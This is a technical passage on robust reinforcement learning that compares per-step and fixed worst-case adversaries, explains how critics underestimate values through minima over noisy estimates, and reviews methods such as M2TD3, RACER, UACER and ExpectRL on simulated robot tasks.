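The per-step calculation works backward from the end of the route. At the second bend of the direct route, the worst wind is from the right, and the vehicle earns 0. At the first bend, the worst wind is from the left, and the vehicle earns 0 there plus 0.9 times the value of 0 from the second bend. The total of 0 is the value of a trip with left wind at the first bend and right wind at the second, which never happens.

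The per-step search therefore ranks the cautious route first, 7.6 to 0, although the direct route has a higher return in either real wind, by 1.4 in left wind and by 2.4 in right wind. A designer who plans for the worst fixed wind would choose the cautious route only if its reward were more than about 4.74 per bend, since 1.9 × 4.74 ≈ 9. The per-step search would rank it first even at a reward of 0.01 per bend.

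On a longer road, the gap grows between the direct route's value in the worse fixed wind and its value when the worst wind is chosen at every step. If the same pair of bends repeats forever, the direct route is worth about 47.4 in the worse of the two fixed winds, and the cautious route is worth 40. The direct route is still worth 0 when the worst wind is chosen at every step.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a similar example with two states, A and B. The agent has no choices, starts in A and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The adversary sets the probability that the next state is A, which must be the same from both states. If the adversary can change this probability at every step, it alternates between sending the agent to B and back to A, and the return is 0. If it must keep one probability forever, the lowest return it can force with γ = 0.9 is about 4.99 out of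 a possible 10, by sending the agent to A about 47% of the time. The alternating adversary doesn't need to see the current state either, because its last move determined where the agent is.

### When lower values change the policy

Lowering every action's value by the same amount, or multiplying all values by the same positive number, does not change which action is best. In the two-bend example, however, the per-step minimum lowers the direct route from 9 to 0 and leaves the cautious route at 7.6. If action A leads action B by m when ω stays fixed, and the per-step minimum lowers A by x and B by y, the ranking reverses when x − y is greater than m. In the example, x is 9, y is 0 and m is 1.4, so it reverses. Had the cautious route also lost 9, the critic's predictions would have been far too low for a fixed ω, but the vehicle would still have correctly taken the direct route.

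Value estimates tend to fall unevenly because an action's value drops only as much as its outcome depends on the conditions. If the adversary can change the floor at every step, the value of a fast gait that needs good grip can drop sharply, while the value of standing still barely changes. An actor that follows the critic's gradient then moves toward actions that the adversary cannot affect, including poor ones.

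*Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that adding a constant to every reward does not change which policies are optimal, but its model assumes that episodes never end. In many simulated robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls. If staying upright earns 0.3 per step and an adversary subtracts 0.5 from every reward, each further step gives a reward of −0.2, and the best policy is to fall at once. Subtracting the same amount at every step lowers the total reward more for policies that stay up longer.

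### What the adversary sees and what the agent can learn

Another example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows how much the adversary's knowledge matters. The agent chooses between two doors, one leading to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to a room with no reward, and returns to the doors from either room. The adversary decides which door leads to the reward. If the agent always knew which door that was, its return with γ = 0.9 would be about 4.74.

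| When the adversary picks the good door | Best worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Once, before the start, against an agent with memory | 4.29 |
| Once, before the start, against an agent without memory | 2.37 |
| At every visit, before the agent chooses | 2.37 |
| At every visit, after the agent chooses | 0 |

Suppose an adversary chooses which of two doors is good. If that choice is fixed, an agent with memory can pick a door at random on its first visit, see where it leads, and choose correctly on every later visit. If the adversary can change the good door at every visit, the agent learns nothing from one visit that helps on the next, so it can do no better than pick at random each time. If the adversary sees the agent's choice before deciding which door is good, picking at random doesn't help either.

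The operator T above describes the last row. It takes the minimum inside the maximum, separately for each action, so the adversary chooses after seeing the action. If the adversary must choose without seeing the action, the minimum moves outside the choice of action, and the best policy may have to randomize, as it does here.

The top two rows show a disadvantage of the per-step model. A robot whose mass stays fixed for a whole episode could in principle estimate that mass from the first few steps and adjust. Training against an adversary that may change the mass at any step removes the reason to learn this. Policies without memory, such as the actors of M2TD3 and M3DDPG, are unaffected because they see only the current state.

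### The comparison on 19 tasks

Tanabe and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on simulated robots. They built 19 tasks from six standard environments in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the four-legged Ant, the running HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, a humanoid that has to stand up and a cart that balances a pole. In each task, one, two or three parameters may vary within an interval, and the number in the task's name is the number of parameters that vary. For example, the torso mass varies in Ant 1 and the floor friction in HalfCheetah 1. Two extra tasks, marked "Small", use a narrower interval.

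Tanabe and colleagues trained 10 policies with each method on each task, for 2 million steps with one parameter, 4 million with two and 5 million with three. They ran each policy for 30 episodes in every combination of 10 equally spaced values per parameter, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 test environments. The worst-case return is the lowest of the 30-episode averages. The parameters stay fixed during each test episode, so the test measures the fixed worst case.

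The grid can miss the true minimum between its points, and the lowest of 1,000 noisy averages tends to lie below the lowest true average. Both flaws apply equally to all methods. In Hopper 2 and Hopper 3, the interval for the torso mass ends at 3.0 while the reference value is 3.53, so the nominal environment lies outside the range. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses the same protocol and interval.

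M2TD3 is hard to compare fairly with M3DDPG because it builds on a stronger base learner. Tanabe and colleagues therefore also ran their method on DDPG, as M2-DDPG. M2-DDPG and M3DDPG have the same base learner, the same network sizes and a critic that takes ω as input, but they use different values of ω in the target. The table gives the mean and standard error of the worst-case returns over the 10 training runs.

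| Task | M2-DDPG | M3DDPG | Lead of M2-DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 1,280 ± 190 | 490 ± 120 | 790 |
| Ant 2 | 950 ± 200 | −250 ± 130 | 1,200 |
| Ant 3 | −1,130 ± 280 | −1,380 ± 220 | 250 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 2,240 ± 250 | −130 ± 120 | 2,370 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,540 ± 230 | −580 ± 60 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 1,200 ± 220 | −660 ± 80 | 1,860 |
| Hopper 1 | 538 ± 43 | 414 ± 60 | 124 |
| Hopper 2 | 430 ± 57 | 258 ± 29 | 172 |
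| Hopper 3 | 225 ± 29 | 73 ± 11 | 152 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 80,900 ± 9,200 | 80,000 ± 7,800 | 900 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 62,400 ± 5,400 | 63,700 ± 7,200 | −1,300 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 59,600 ± 5,800 | 60,100 ± 3,800 | −500 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 649 ± 133 | 109 ± 71 | 540 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 110 ± 62 | 2 ± 0 | 108 |
| Walker 1 | 1,190 ± 170 | 890 ± 180 | 300 |
| Walker 2 | 850 ± 120 | 390 ± 110 | 460 |
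| Walker 3 | 820 ± 130 | 280 ± 90 | 540 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 4,510 ± 180 | 1,260 ± 380 | 3,250 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 1,400 ± 190 | 1,390 ± 210 | 10 |

M2-DDPG is ahead of M3DDPG on 17 of the 19 tasks, though Small Hopper 1 and HumanoidStandup 1 are practically ties. M3DDPG leads on HumanoidStandup 2 and 3, but by much less than the uncertainty. On 11 tasks, including all three HalfCheetah tasks and two of the three Ant tasks, M2-DDPG's lead is more than twice the standard error of the difference.

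Tanabe and colleagues attribute the result to M3DDPG being too conservative, because it is trained against the worst ω at each time step, a stronger adversary than these tasks require. This explanation fits the two-bend example. It also fits the average returns over the grid, where M2-DDPG leads on 18 of 19 tasks, because a policy trained against impossible combinations should lose reward in ordinary conditions too.

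Tanabe and colleagues measured returns, not the critics' predictions, so it is an inference that the extra minimum in the target made the critic's values fall unevenly and misled the actor. M3DDPG's search is a single gradient step, which may have found only part of the per-step minimum. The two methods also differ in how they search for the worst ω. M2-DDPG applies the whole M2TD3 procedure to another base learner and keeps several candidates, while the adapted M3DDPG follows only one. Since extra candidates seemed to help M2TD3 on the pendulum task, some of M2-DDPG's lead there may come from the better search.

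Some of M3DDPG's scores also look more like failed learning than caution. A HalfCheetah that hardly moved would score close to zero in every environment, but M3DDPG's worst-case return on HalfCheetah 3 is −660. A cleaner experiment would change only the ω in M2-DDPG's target and record both the critic's predictions and the measured returns.

### Where the per-step model is right

Tanabe and colleagues designed their method for conditions that stay fixed during an episode. One of their examples is an aging robot arm, whose dynamics drift over months but hardly change within one short episode. Other conditions do change within an episode, as when the wind turns, someone pushes a robot, or a walking robot steps from tile onto carpet. If the wind in the example can turn between the bends, the direct route really can earn 0, and a designer who wants a guarantee should choose the cautious route.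 A critic trained for the fixed worst case would wrongly estimate 9.

The per-step value is also a valid lower bound when conditions stay fixed, because it never exceeds the fixed worst case. If a policy's per-step value is good enough for the job, the designer can deploy the policy without knowing whether ω changes. The cautious route, for example, earns at least 7.6 in every wind.

But conditions can change without working against the agent. Suppose the wind at each bend blows from either side with equal probability, independently of the other bend. The direct route then earns 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 on average, against 7.6 for the cautious one, but it earns nothing on one trip in four. Whether the cautious route is better depends on how bad a trip with no reward would be. Nikulski and colleagues object to worst-case analysis because it assumes an environment that works against the agent, and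 they optimize the average over the uncertainty set instead. Kim and Sreenath consider it too pessimistic to prepare for every possible model and too fragile to prepare only for the nominal one.

There are also sets between a single fixed ω and complete freedom in every state. The 2018 paper *Robust Markov Decision Process* (not the similarly titled lecture notes cited above) links the states by making the transition probabilities a linear function of an uncertain matrix of factors. The adversary chooses the factors, and because several states can depend on the same factor, a choice that hurts the agent in one state also affects others. Under a further assumption, an algorithm can efficiently compute the best robust policy for such a set, and that policy is also optimal for one particular environment in the set. The result is much less conservative than full rectangularity, but the designer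 has to know which factors the states share. Another compromise lets the adversary act at every step but change ω only slowly.

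## Underestimation from errors in the critic

A per-step adversary would lower the critic's predictions even if the critic made no errors. In practice, critics are neural networks trained on limited data, so their predictions contain errors, and taking a minimum over them tends to select predictions that are too low. This pushes the critic below the value it is meant to estimate, and the extra drop does not reflect danger in any environment.

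### The minimum of noisy estimates

Suppose a critic predicts the value of one state under several settings ω, and each prediction is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. The lowest prediction can never exceed the prediction for the truly worst setting, which on average equals the true minimum. The lowest prediction is therefore at or below the true minimum on average, and strictly below it if another setting sometimes gets a lower prediction than the worst setting.

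For two settings, the size of the shift follows from an identity:

min(q₀, q₁) = (q₀ + q₁)/2 − |q₀ − q₁|/2

If both settings have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the first term is right on average. The distance |q₀ − q₁| averages 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the minimum is about 0.56σ too low. The shift grows with the number of estimates:

| Independent estimates | Average shift of the minimum |
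|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56σ |
| 3 | −0.85σ |
| 5 | −1.16σ |
| 10 | −1.54σ |

The full shift occurs only when the true values are equal. With two settings, it falls to 0.20σ when one is worse by σ, and to less than 0.01σ when one is worse by 3σ. The error is therefore largest where ω hardly matters and caution is unnecessary, unlike the effect of a per-step adversary, which lowers values most where ω matters.

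Shared errors reduce the shift. Mankowitz and colleagues use the lowest of three predictions in the target, one for the next state from each perturbed simulator. Independent errors would cost up to 0.85σ, but the three next states usually lie close together and one network values them all. An error that raises or lowers all three predictions equally has no influence on which is lowest. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, use a formula for two correlated normal errors. For errors of equal size with correlation ρ, it reduces to a shift of

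−σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

This is −0.56σ when ρ = 0 and −0.18σ when ρ = 0.9, and it vanishes when the errors are identical.

### How the shift accumulates

A constant drop in the targets grows to 1/(1 − γ) times its size by the time training has settled. If the minimum takes an amount b off the predicted value of the next state, it lowers every target by γb, so the critic's average error e settles at

e = −γb/(1 − γ)

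With σ = 1, two independent estimates and γ = 0.99, b is 0.56 and the critic converges to a value about 56 too low. If the true value is 100, errors of 1% therefore reduce the prediction to about 44.

Correlated errors and finite episodes make the real underestimation smaller. Two critics trained on the same replay buffer and towards the same target share much of their error. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.9, the accumulated shift is about −18. A single critic that takes ω as an input probably has even more strongly correlated errors, because the same weights produce its predictions for every ω. The shift also stops accumulating when the episode ends, so with 100 steps remaining it reaches only about −35 even if the errors are independent.

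An algorithm can also keep the minimum out of the targets. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* proposes IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), which collects a growing list of bad environments and solves each one as an ordinary, non-robust problem. It takes the minimum over the resulting value functions afterwards, when it chooses actions, so the shift enters once and is not multiplied by 99. The drawbacks are that separately trained networks share fewer errors and that the list grows, both of which can enlarge the shift. The paper proves that adding an environment can never raise the combined value, but if the value functions are noisy, part of each fall comes from including one more noisy estimate in the minimum.

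### Errors that the adversary's search finds

A gradient search over ω finds low predictions by following the critic's slope downwards rather than by chance. It does this whether the slope is real or a product of the critic's errors, and false slopes are most likely where the critic was trained on few records.

Suppose the true value does not depend on ω, but the fitted critic happens to have a slope of 10 per unit of ω. If M3DDPG's one-step search moves ω by 0.01 against that slope, the prediction falls by about 0.1. A slope of −10 would produce the same fall, because the search would move ω the other way. The effects of random slopes on the prediction therefore never cancel out. Since M3DDPG uses the lowered prediction in its target, a loss of 0.1 at every next state accumulates to 9.9 at γ = 0.99.

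In M2TD3, a false minimum misleads only the actor, which learns to cope with a danger that doesn't exist. As training proceeds, the sampler draws ω increasingly near the candidates for the worst case. If the critic's prediction is too low at some ω, the candidates move there, the sampler collects episodes nearby, and the new data raise the prediction, so the error tends to disappear. If the prediction is too high at the true worst ω, the candidates stay away and few new data arrive there, especially late in training, so the error can survive until deployment. This overestimate also makes the critic look better, because it raises the predicted worst case.

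### Why algorithms use twin critics

The actor's update, by contrast, moves the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, and some of these ratings are high because of error. The target then evaluates the actor's choice with a similar critic, so the overestimate feeds back into training. With two equally good actions and independent errors, the higher prediction is 0.56σ too high on average, and this upward bias accumulates in the same way as the downward one.

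TD3 counters overestimation by using the lower of two critics' predictions in its target. By the identity above, this equals the mean of the two minus half their absolute difference, so any disagreement between the critics lowers the target, whatever its cause.

The lower of the two critics' predictions can be too high or too low. If both critics overestimate by ε on average and their errors have size σ and correlation ρ, the formula of Saglam and colleagues puts the average error of the lower prediction at ε − σ√((1 − ρ)/π). The lower prediction is therefore an underestimate on average when σ is more than about 1.8 times ε for independent critics, or about 5.6 times ε at ρ = 0.9. Saglam and colleagues argue that widely varying rewards increase σ enough to cause underestimation.

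They also tested the argument on six simulated control tasks without an adversary. At points during a million training steps, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes from random starts, averaged the discounted rewards, and compared this average with the critics' predictions on the same episodes. TD3's critics overestimated at first and later underestimated. On the four-legged Ant, the gap kept growing as the policy improved, while on Humanoid and two other tasks it stabilized once the true values stopped changing.

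They add a third critic and use min(max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃) in the target. In their model, this halves the shift caused by taking the minimum of two critics. In the experiments, underestimation was negligible on some tasks and slightly above half of TD3's on others. Returns matched or exceeded those of TD3 over 12 tasks.

Saglam and colleagues still consider underestimation less harmful than overestimation because they hold that it doesn't accumulate. The formula for e contradicts this, because a constant shift accumulates equally in both directions. Underestimates spread less because of the actor, which favors overestimated actions and avoids underestimated ones. The agent may therefore neglect a good action for a long time, as Saglam and colleagues also note.

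Twin critics were designed to offset the actor's search, which pushes predictions up. Robust training adds a search over ω in the target that pushes predictions down, and twin critics push them down further. Even so, when Tanabe and colleagues ran their method with and without the TD3 techniques, which include twin critics, the version with them had the higher worst-case return on 18 of 19 tasks. On Ant 1, it scored 3,840 with them and 1,280 without. TD3 also adds noise to the next action and updates the actor less often, so the gain cannot be attributed to twin critics alone. But their downward bias evidently did not outweigh the benefits of the TD3 techniques together, so the bias alone is not enough reason to drop twin critics from robust methods.

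### RACER: penalizing disagreement

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (September 2026) argues that an adversary makes the critics' estimates more uncertain and drives them apart, so that their minimum is persistently low. Its method, RACER, penalizes the gap between the estimates and also restrains the adversary when the robot is in trouble.

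Like RARL, RACER trains an agent against an adversary that applies forces. Both the agent and the adversary use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that has twin critics and rewards a policy for acting randomly. The experiments add RACER to QARL, a version of RARL that gradually strengthens its adversary.

The critics' usual loss is the sum of their squared distances from the target. RACER adds

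λ × average of (q₀ − q₁)² / (4(S + δ))

where S is the average size of the predictions, δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target keeps the minimum, so the conservative bias of twin critics remains but has less disagreement to act on. The researchers do not force the critics to be equal, because identical critics would be no better than one.

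As printed, however, the penalty is extremely weak. Suppose the two critics lie a distance d apart, with the target halfway between them. The usual loss pulls each critic towards the target with a slope of d, and the penalty adds a slope of λd/(2S). The policies in these experiments earn at most about 1 per step, so an S of 50 is plausible. With the recommended λ of 10⁻⁴, the penalty then increases the slope by one part in a million. Unless the code differs from the formula, the penalty can hardly have changed the critics.

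Dividing by S also fails to make the penalty approximately independent of the scale of the values, contrary to the researchers' description. If all values become ten times larger, the usual loss grows a hundredfold but the penalty grows only tenfold.

The other part of RACER changes the adversary's reward from −r to

−(r + R(s))

where R(s) is a risk score that is zero in safe states and grows as the robot gets into difficulty. For the walking robot, R(s) rises when the torso is lower than 1.2, when its uprightness falls below 1 or when its speed exceeds 2. For the cart-pole it rises with the pole's angle and angular velocity beyond set thresholds. Training adjusts the weights of these terms, while the thresholds are set by hand for each task. The adversary loses reward when the robot is close to falling, so it has less reason to finish it off.

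Weakening attacks in risky states could affect the critic in two ways. The critic has higher returns to predict, and the replay buffer fills with states in which the robot still walks, where an accurate critic is most useful. Under ordinary RARL, the walking robot's visited states were scattered, and many had a low torso and almost no speed. With the risk term, they clustered tightly around stable walking. The reverse rule, which strengthens attacks in risky states, gave much worse returns on the walking task than weakening them did.

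The main comparison covers four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, with five random seeds per method. After training, the researchers froze each policy, trained a new adversary against it and recorded the return. The table gives means and standard deviations over the seeds.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
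| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but results vary so much across seeds that its leads are weak evidence. Its lead over QARL is about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference on Walker-Run and less than one standard error on the other tasks. On Hopper-Stand, the standard deviation is as large as the mean.

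The researchers also varied λ and tested the policies without an adversary, over a grid of changed masses, friction coefficients and similar parameters. The scores differ from those in the test above.

| λ | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 214 ± 48 | 93 ± 131 | 233 ± 35 | 295 ± 28 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 239 ± 55 | 67 ± 63 | 232 ± 33 | 294 ± 23 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 264 ± 46 | 132 ± 144 | 241 ± 21 | 301 ± 36 |
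| 10⁻³ | 205 ± 56 | 88 ± 58 | 221 ± 21 | 285 ± 16 |
| 10⁻² | 216 ± 49 | 122 ± 34 | 240 ± 26 | 298 ± 36 |

Weights of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² improve the mean on all four tasks, but 10⁻³ lowers it on all four. If the penalty were too weak at low weights and too strong at high ones, the results would have a single peak. The researchers acknowledge that the effect is not monotonic and recommend 10⁻⁴ as a moderate setting. Differences between seeds seem a more likely explanation, given how little the penalty as printed can do. The largest gain, 50 points on Walker-Run, is only about 1.7 standard errors.

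The disagreement between the critics during training was also smaller and steadier under RACER than under QARL. The penalty may not explain this difference, because the comparison adds the penalty and the risk term together, and a less destructive adversary could bring the critics closer without any penalty. In separate runs with only one of the two, the risk term mainly sped up early learning, and the penalty mainly made the curves smoother.

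Even if it worked, a penalty on disagreement between critics would correct only part of the error. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-VI*, a method for more reliable targets in training without an adversary, that disagreement cannot reveal a fluctuation that both critics share. For example, two critics that both underestimate a value by 50 agree perfectly. CARE-VI therefore adds a fixed allowance for shared noise to its measure of uncertainty. It also ranks possible next actions with one pair of critics and checks the value of the chosen action with a separately trained critic.

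The same separation could help in a search over ω. If one critic picks the worst ω and another, with independent errors, estimates its value, the choice of ω does not bias the second critic's estimate downward. On average, that estimate equals the true value of the chosen ω, which is never below the true minimum. M3DDPG instead uses the same critic to pick ω and estimate its value.

### UACER: an optimistic ensemble

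The same five researchers had tried a different remedy in December 2025. Their earlier method, *UACER*, gives each player five critics in place of two and makes the combined prediction optimistic. Different initial weights and randomly chosen activation functions keep the critics from making the same errors. All five learn from one target, in which the next-state value is

mean of the five predictions + β × their standard deviation

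The actor trains on the same combination. The factor β falls from 1 to about 0.34 halfway through training and about 0.19 at the end, so the combined value stays above the mean throughout. If the critics' errors were independent and averaged zero, the combined value would be 0.94σ too high at the start and about 0.18σ too high at the end, while the minimum of five such critics would be 1.16σ too low.

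UACER includes a theorem that the combined estimate approaches the true value as training goes on. The proof assumes that each critic is unbiased, which is the point in doubt. It also assumes that the mean of five critics has no error, which would require infinitely many critics.

The experiments use the same base method and number of seeds as RACER's, the same test with a newly trained adversary, and two of the same tasks.

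| Method | Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

The UACER paper labels the numbers after the ± as standard errors. The RACER paper gives the same numbers for QARL on Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run but labels them standard deviations, so one of the labels is wrong. UACER's lead is large on Hopper-Hop and small on Cheetah-Run under either label. UACER also scored higher than the later RACER on Walker-Run, 342 to 300, although the RACER paper doesn't include UACER among its baselines.

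The researchers also replaced UACER's optimistic rule with three pessimistic ones: the minimum of the five critics, and the mean minus the standard deviation with either a falling or a rising weight. All three did worse on all four tasks. When they removed one component of UACER at a time, replacing the optimistic rule with the minimum reduced performance the most. The calculation for noisy minima would predict this, since the minimum of five estimates falls about twice as far below their mean as the minimum of two.

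The success may come partly from exploration, though. On Hopper-Hop, the researchers also tried a plain mean (β = 0), which adds neither optimism nor pessimism, and it did worse than a β that starts high and decays. If removing bias had been the whole benefit, the plain mean should have done at least as well. Early optimism encourages the agent to try actions on which the critics disagree, and the researchers credit part of the gain to this exploration.

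In tests on two tasks with 2 to 10 critics, performance leveled off or fell beyond five critics. On Cheetah-Run, UACER's score dropped more between successive evaluations than the scores of four of its five competitors. The researchers also tuned the adversary's force limits by hand for each task, partly to keep the agent's policy from collapsing, so the ensemble has not been tested against an adversary of arbitrary strength.

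### ExpectRL: one critic and a lopsided loss

Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, get rid of the second critic. Their method, ExpectRL, trains a single critic with a loss that punishes predictions above the target more than predictions below it. For a target y and a prediction Q, the loss is

α(y − Q)² if y is above Q, and (1 − α)(y − Q)² if y is below Q

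With α = 0.5 this is the usual squared loss. With α = 0.2, a prediction that is 5 too high costs four times as much as one that is 5 too low. (The paper's formula for the critic's loss has Q − y in place of y − Q. Taken literally, with α below 0.5, it would make the critic optimistic. The paper's own definition of an expectile gives the version above.)

The prediction that minimizes this loss is called the α-expectile of the targets. Suppose an action leads to next states worth 100 and 90 with equal probability. The mean is 95, and the 0.2-expectile is 92. An adversary that could change the relative weight of the two states by a factor of up to (1 − α)/α = 4 would also lower the value to 92, since 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 90 = 92. Clavier and colleagues prove that, in general, the expectile value function equals a robust value function in which the adversary may reweight next states within such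 a limit, so the loss produces intended caution without any search for the worst case.

In a deterministic simulator, however, a state and an action have only one next state, so the adversary of the theorem has nothing to reweight. The targets for that pair still vary during training, because the target networks change and TD3 adds noise to the next action. The lopsided loss lowers the prediction in response to this variation. For normally distributed targets with standard deviation σ, the expectile lies 0.55σ below the mean at α = 0.2, 0.34σ below at 0.3 and 0.16σ below at 0.4. The figure at α = 0.2 is close to the 0.56σ for the minimum of two independent critics. The two σ's measure different things, but the similarity suggests why one critic with this loss can replace two. The designer can also adjust the size of the underestimate through α, whereas the minimum of two critics has a fixed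 effect.

Clavier and colleagues tested this without an adversary, over 10 seeds, and chose the best α for each task from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The table gives mean returns and standard errors.

| Task | TD3, twin critics | TD3, one critic | ExpectRL, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,650 ± 330 | 1,900 ± 70 | 4,460 ± 120 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,910 ± 140 | 10,360 ± 540 | 10,420 ± 130 |
| Hopper | 2,880 ± 100 | 2,020 ± 90 | 3,100 ± 50 |
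| Walker | 2,950 ± 120 | 2,350 ± 250 | 3,220 ± 110 |
| HumanoidStandup | 110,100 ± 9,000 | 108,700 ± 9,000 | 119,700 ± 5,000 |

A single critic with the usual loss did worst on every task, which confirms that some downward correction is useful. The best amount varied by task. Results were best with α at 0.2 or 0.3 on Ant, Hopper and Walker, and with a weaker correction, α at 0.4, on HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup. A version that picks α automatically, favoring values after which the episode reward rose, came close to the best fixed choice.

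Clavier and colleagues combined ExpectRL with domain randomization to improve robustness, and tested the combination on 15 of the 19 tasks that Tanabe and colleagues had built. Under domain randomization, a critic that doesn't see ω gets different targets for the same state and action, depending on which environment produced the record, and ExpectRL's loss pulls its prediction towards the lower ones. Compared with M2TD3, the combination had a higher worst-case return on 9 tasks and a higher average return on 14. Compared with domain randomization alone, it had a higher worst-case return on 10 tasks and a lower average return on 7.

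The comparison makes ExpectRL look somewhat better than it is. Clavier and colleagues tuned α for each task, and the best of several noisy scores is too high on average for the same reason that the lowest of several noisy predictions is too low. If four settings were equally good, the best score would be about one standard error too high on average. Nearly all the M2TD3 figures come from other runs, which Tanabe and colleagues had already published. Several of the nine worst-case leads are also small, such as 640 against 620 on Hopper 1. Still, a much simpler method seems to have come close to M2TD3 without keeping any candidates for the worst ω. The automatic choice of α does not work with domain randomization, because a higher reward may only mean that the episode drew an easier environment.

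A single α sets both the caution towards bad environments and the correction for noisy targets. If the critic's predictions fall after α is lowered, it is impossible to tell from the fall alone which of the two caused it.

### Measuring the bias

Disagreement between critics, final returns and falling predictions are all indirect evidence. The direct way to find underestimation bias is to sample the return that the prediction should match. The designer can do this at several points in training:

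1. Freeze the actor and the critics.
2. Choose many starting states and let the actor pick an action in each. Record each critic's prediction, and also the combined prediction that enters the target.
3. Run the frozen policy from those states and actions, without exploration noise, and add up the rewards with the critic's own γ. For SAC, include the reward for randomness, because the critic predicts that too.
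4. Subtract the average return from the average prediction and compute the standard error of the difference.

The environment in step 3 determines what the difference means, so the designer needs three sets of runs.

| Runs in step 3 | Prediction to compare | Meaning of a prediction that is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment | Q(s, a), or Q(s, a, ω) at the nominal ω | Error, if the critic was trained to predict the nominal value; otherwise caution and error combined |
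| Stored ω, held for the whole episode | Q(s, a, ω) with the same ω | Error in a critic such as M2TD3's |
| Adversary that acts at every step | The prediction of a critic with a per-step minimum in its target | Error in that critic |

Together, the runs separate the drop in value caused by the perturbation from the drop caused by critic error. In the earlier example, the nominal value is 1,000, the per-step worst case is 650 and the critic predicts 600. A consistency penalty or a different ensemble rule can recover the 50 points lost to critic error, but it should not change the 350 points lost to the perturbation.

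The adversary from training often lags behind the current policy, so the final evaluation should use a new adversary trained against the frozen actor, as in the final evaluations of RACER and UACER.

Taking the minimum of noisy estimates also biases the measured return. With 1,000 equally hard environments and an error of 10 in each estimated return, the lowest estimate will be about 32 too low on average. This hides underestimation, because it lowers the return that the prediction is compared with. Using one batch of episodes to find the worst environment and a fresh batch to measure the return in it avoids this bias.

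Lillicrap and colleagues, in the original DDPG paper, and Saglam and colleagues compared critics' predictions with sampled returns, but only for ordinary critics in unperturbed environments. M2TD3, RACER, UACER and ExpectRL were evaluated only on returns, except that RACER's evaluation also measured the disagreement between critics. It is therefore unknown how much these robust critics underestimated values, or whether RACER and UACER reduced the underestimation.

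The closest thing to a measurement under an adversary is the stopping rule of IWOCS, the algorithm in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*. After each round, IWOCS finds the worst environment for its current policy and compares the policy's value there with the robust value it had predicted at the starting state. It stops if the two agree within a tolerance. In a small grid world with wind, it found the worst environment by checking every candidate and estimated the policy's value in each from sampled episodes.

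This rule makes it possible to tell estimation error from caution. IWOCS takes its minimum over the best achievable values in the environments found so far, and no policy can earn more than the best achievable value. With exact value functions and a complete search, the prediction is therefore never below the true return in the worst environment. A prediction above that return means that the search has not yet found a bad environment. A prediction clearly below it can only come from estimation error.

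## How the size limit acts on values

Even a critic without errors predicts lower values when the adversary is allowed to perturb the environment more. The designer limits the perturbation, often with a single number, but the limit's effect is hard to guess from its size. A radius of 0.01 halves the value of a task in one kind of perturbation set, while in another it lowers every value without changing the best policy.

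### Ways to state a limit

The limit on a physical parameter is an interval. Kim and Sreenath, for example, train a quadrotor that carries a load of 0 to 0.25 kg on a cable 0 to 0.5 m long. The limit on a push is a maximum force, like the caps set by hand for each task in UACER. An engineer can compare both kinds of limit with the real machine.

A norm ball limits the length of the change to a state. The EACN attack, for example, moves the simulator's state a distance ε in the direction that lowers the critic's prediction fastest. The ball's radius is hard to interpret because the state vector mixes positions and speeds. The shape of the limit also affects how far the state can move. If a state has 25 components, a ball of radius 0.05 limits the length of the change to 0.05, while a box that lets each component move by 0.05 allows a length of up to 0.25.

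Theorists usually limit the distance between p, the probability distribution over next states in the nominal environment, and q, the distribution in the perturbed one. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) analyze four such distances in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn p into q. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q/p) under q, and chi-square divergence is the average of (q/p − 1)² under p. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to move between states, so it has the units of the state. Another option, the contamination set, lets the adversary pick the next state freely with probability δ.

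The same radius limits each adversary differently. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 50 with probability 0.1, so the average is 95. A third state is worth 0, and the action never leads there in the nominal environment. The table gives the lowest average that each adversary can force with a radius of 0.1.

| Limit | Lowest average at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|
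| Total variation | 85.0 |
| Contamination | 85.5 |
| KL divergence | 87.2 |
| Chi-square divergence | 90.3 |

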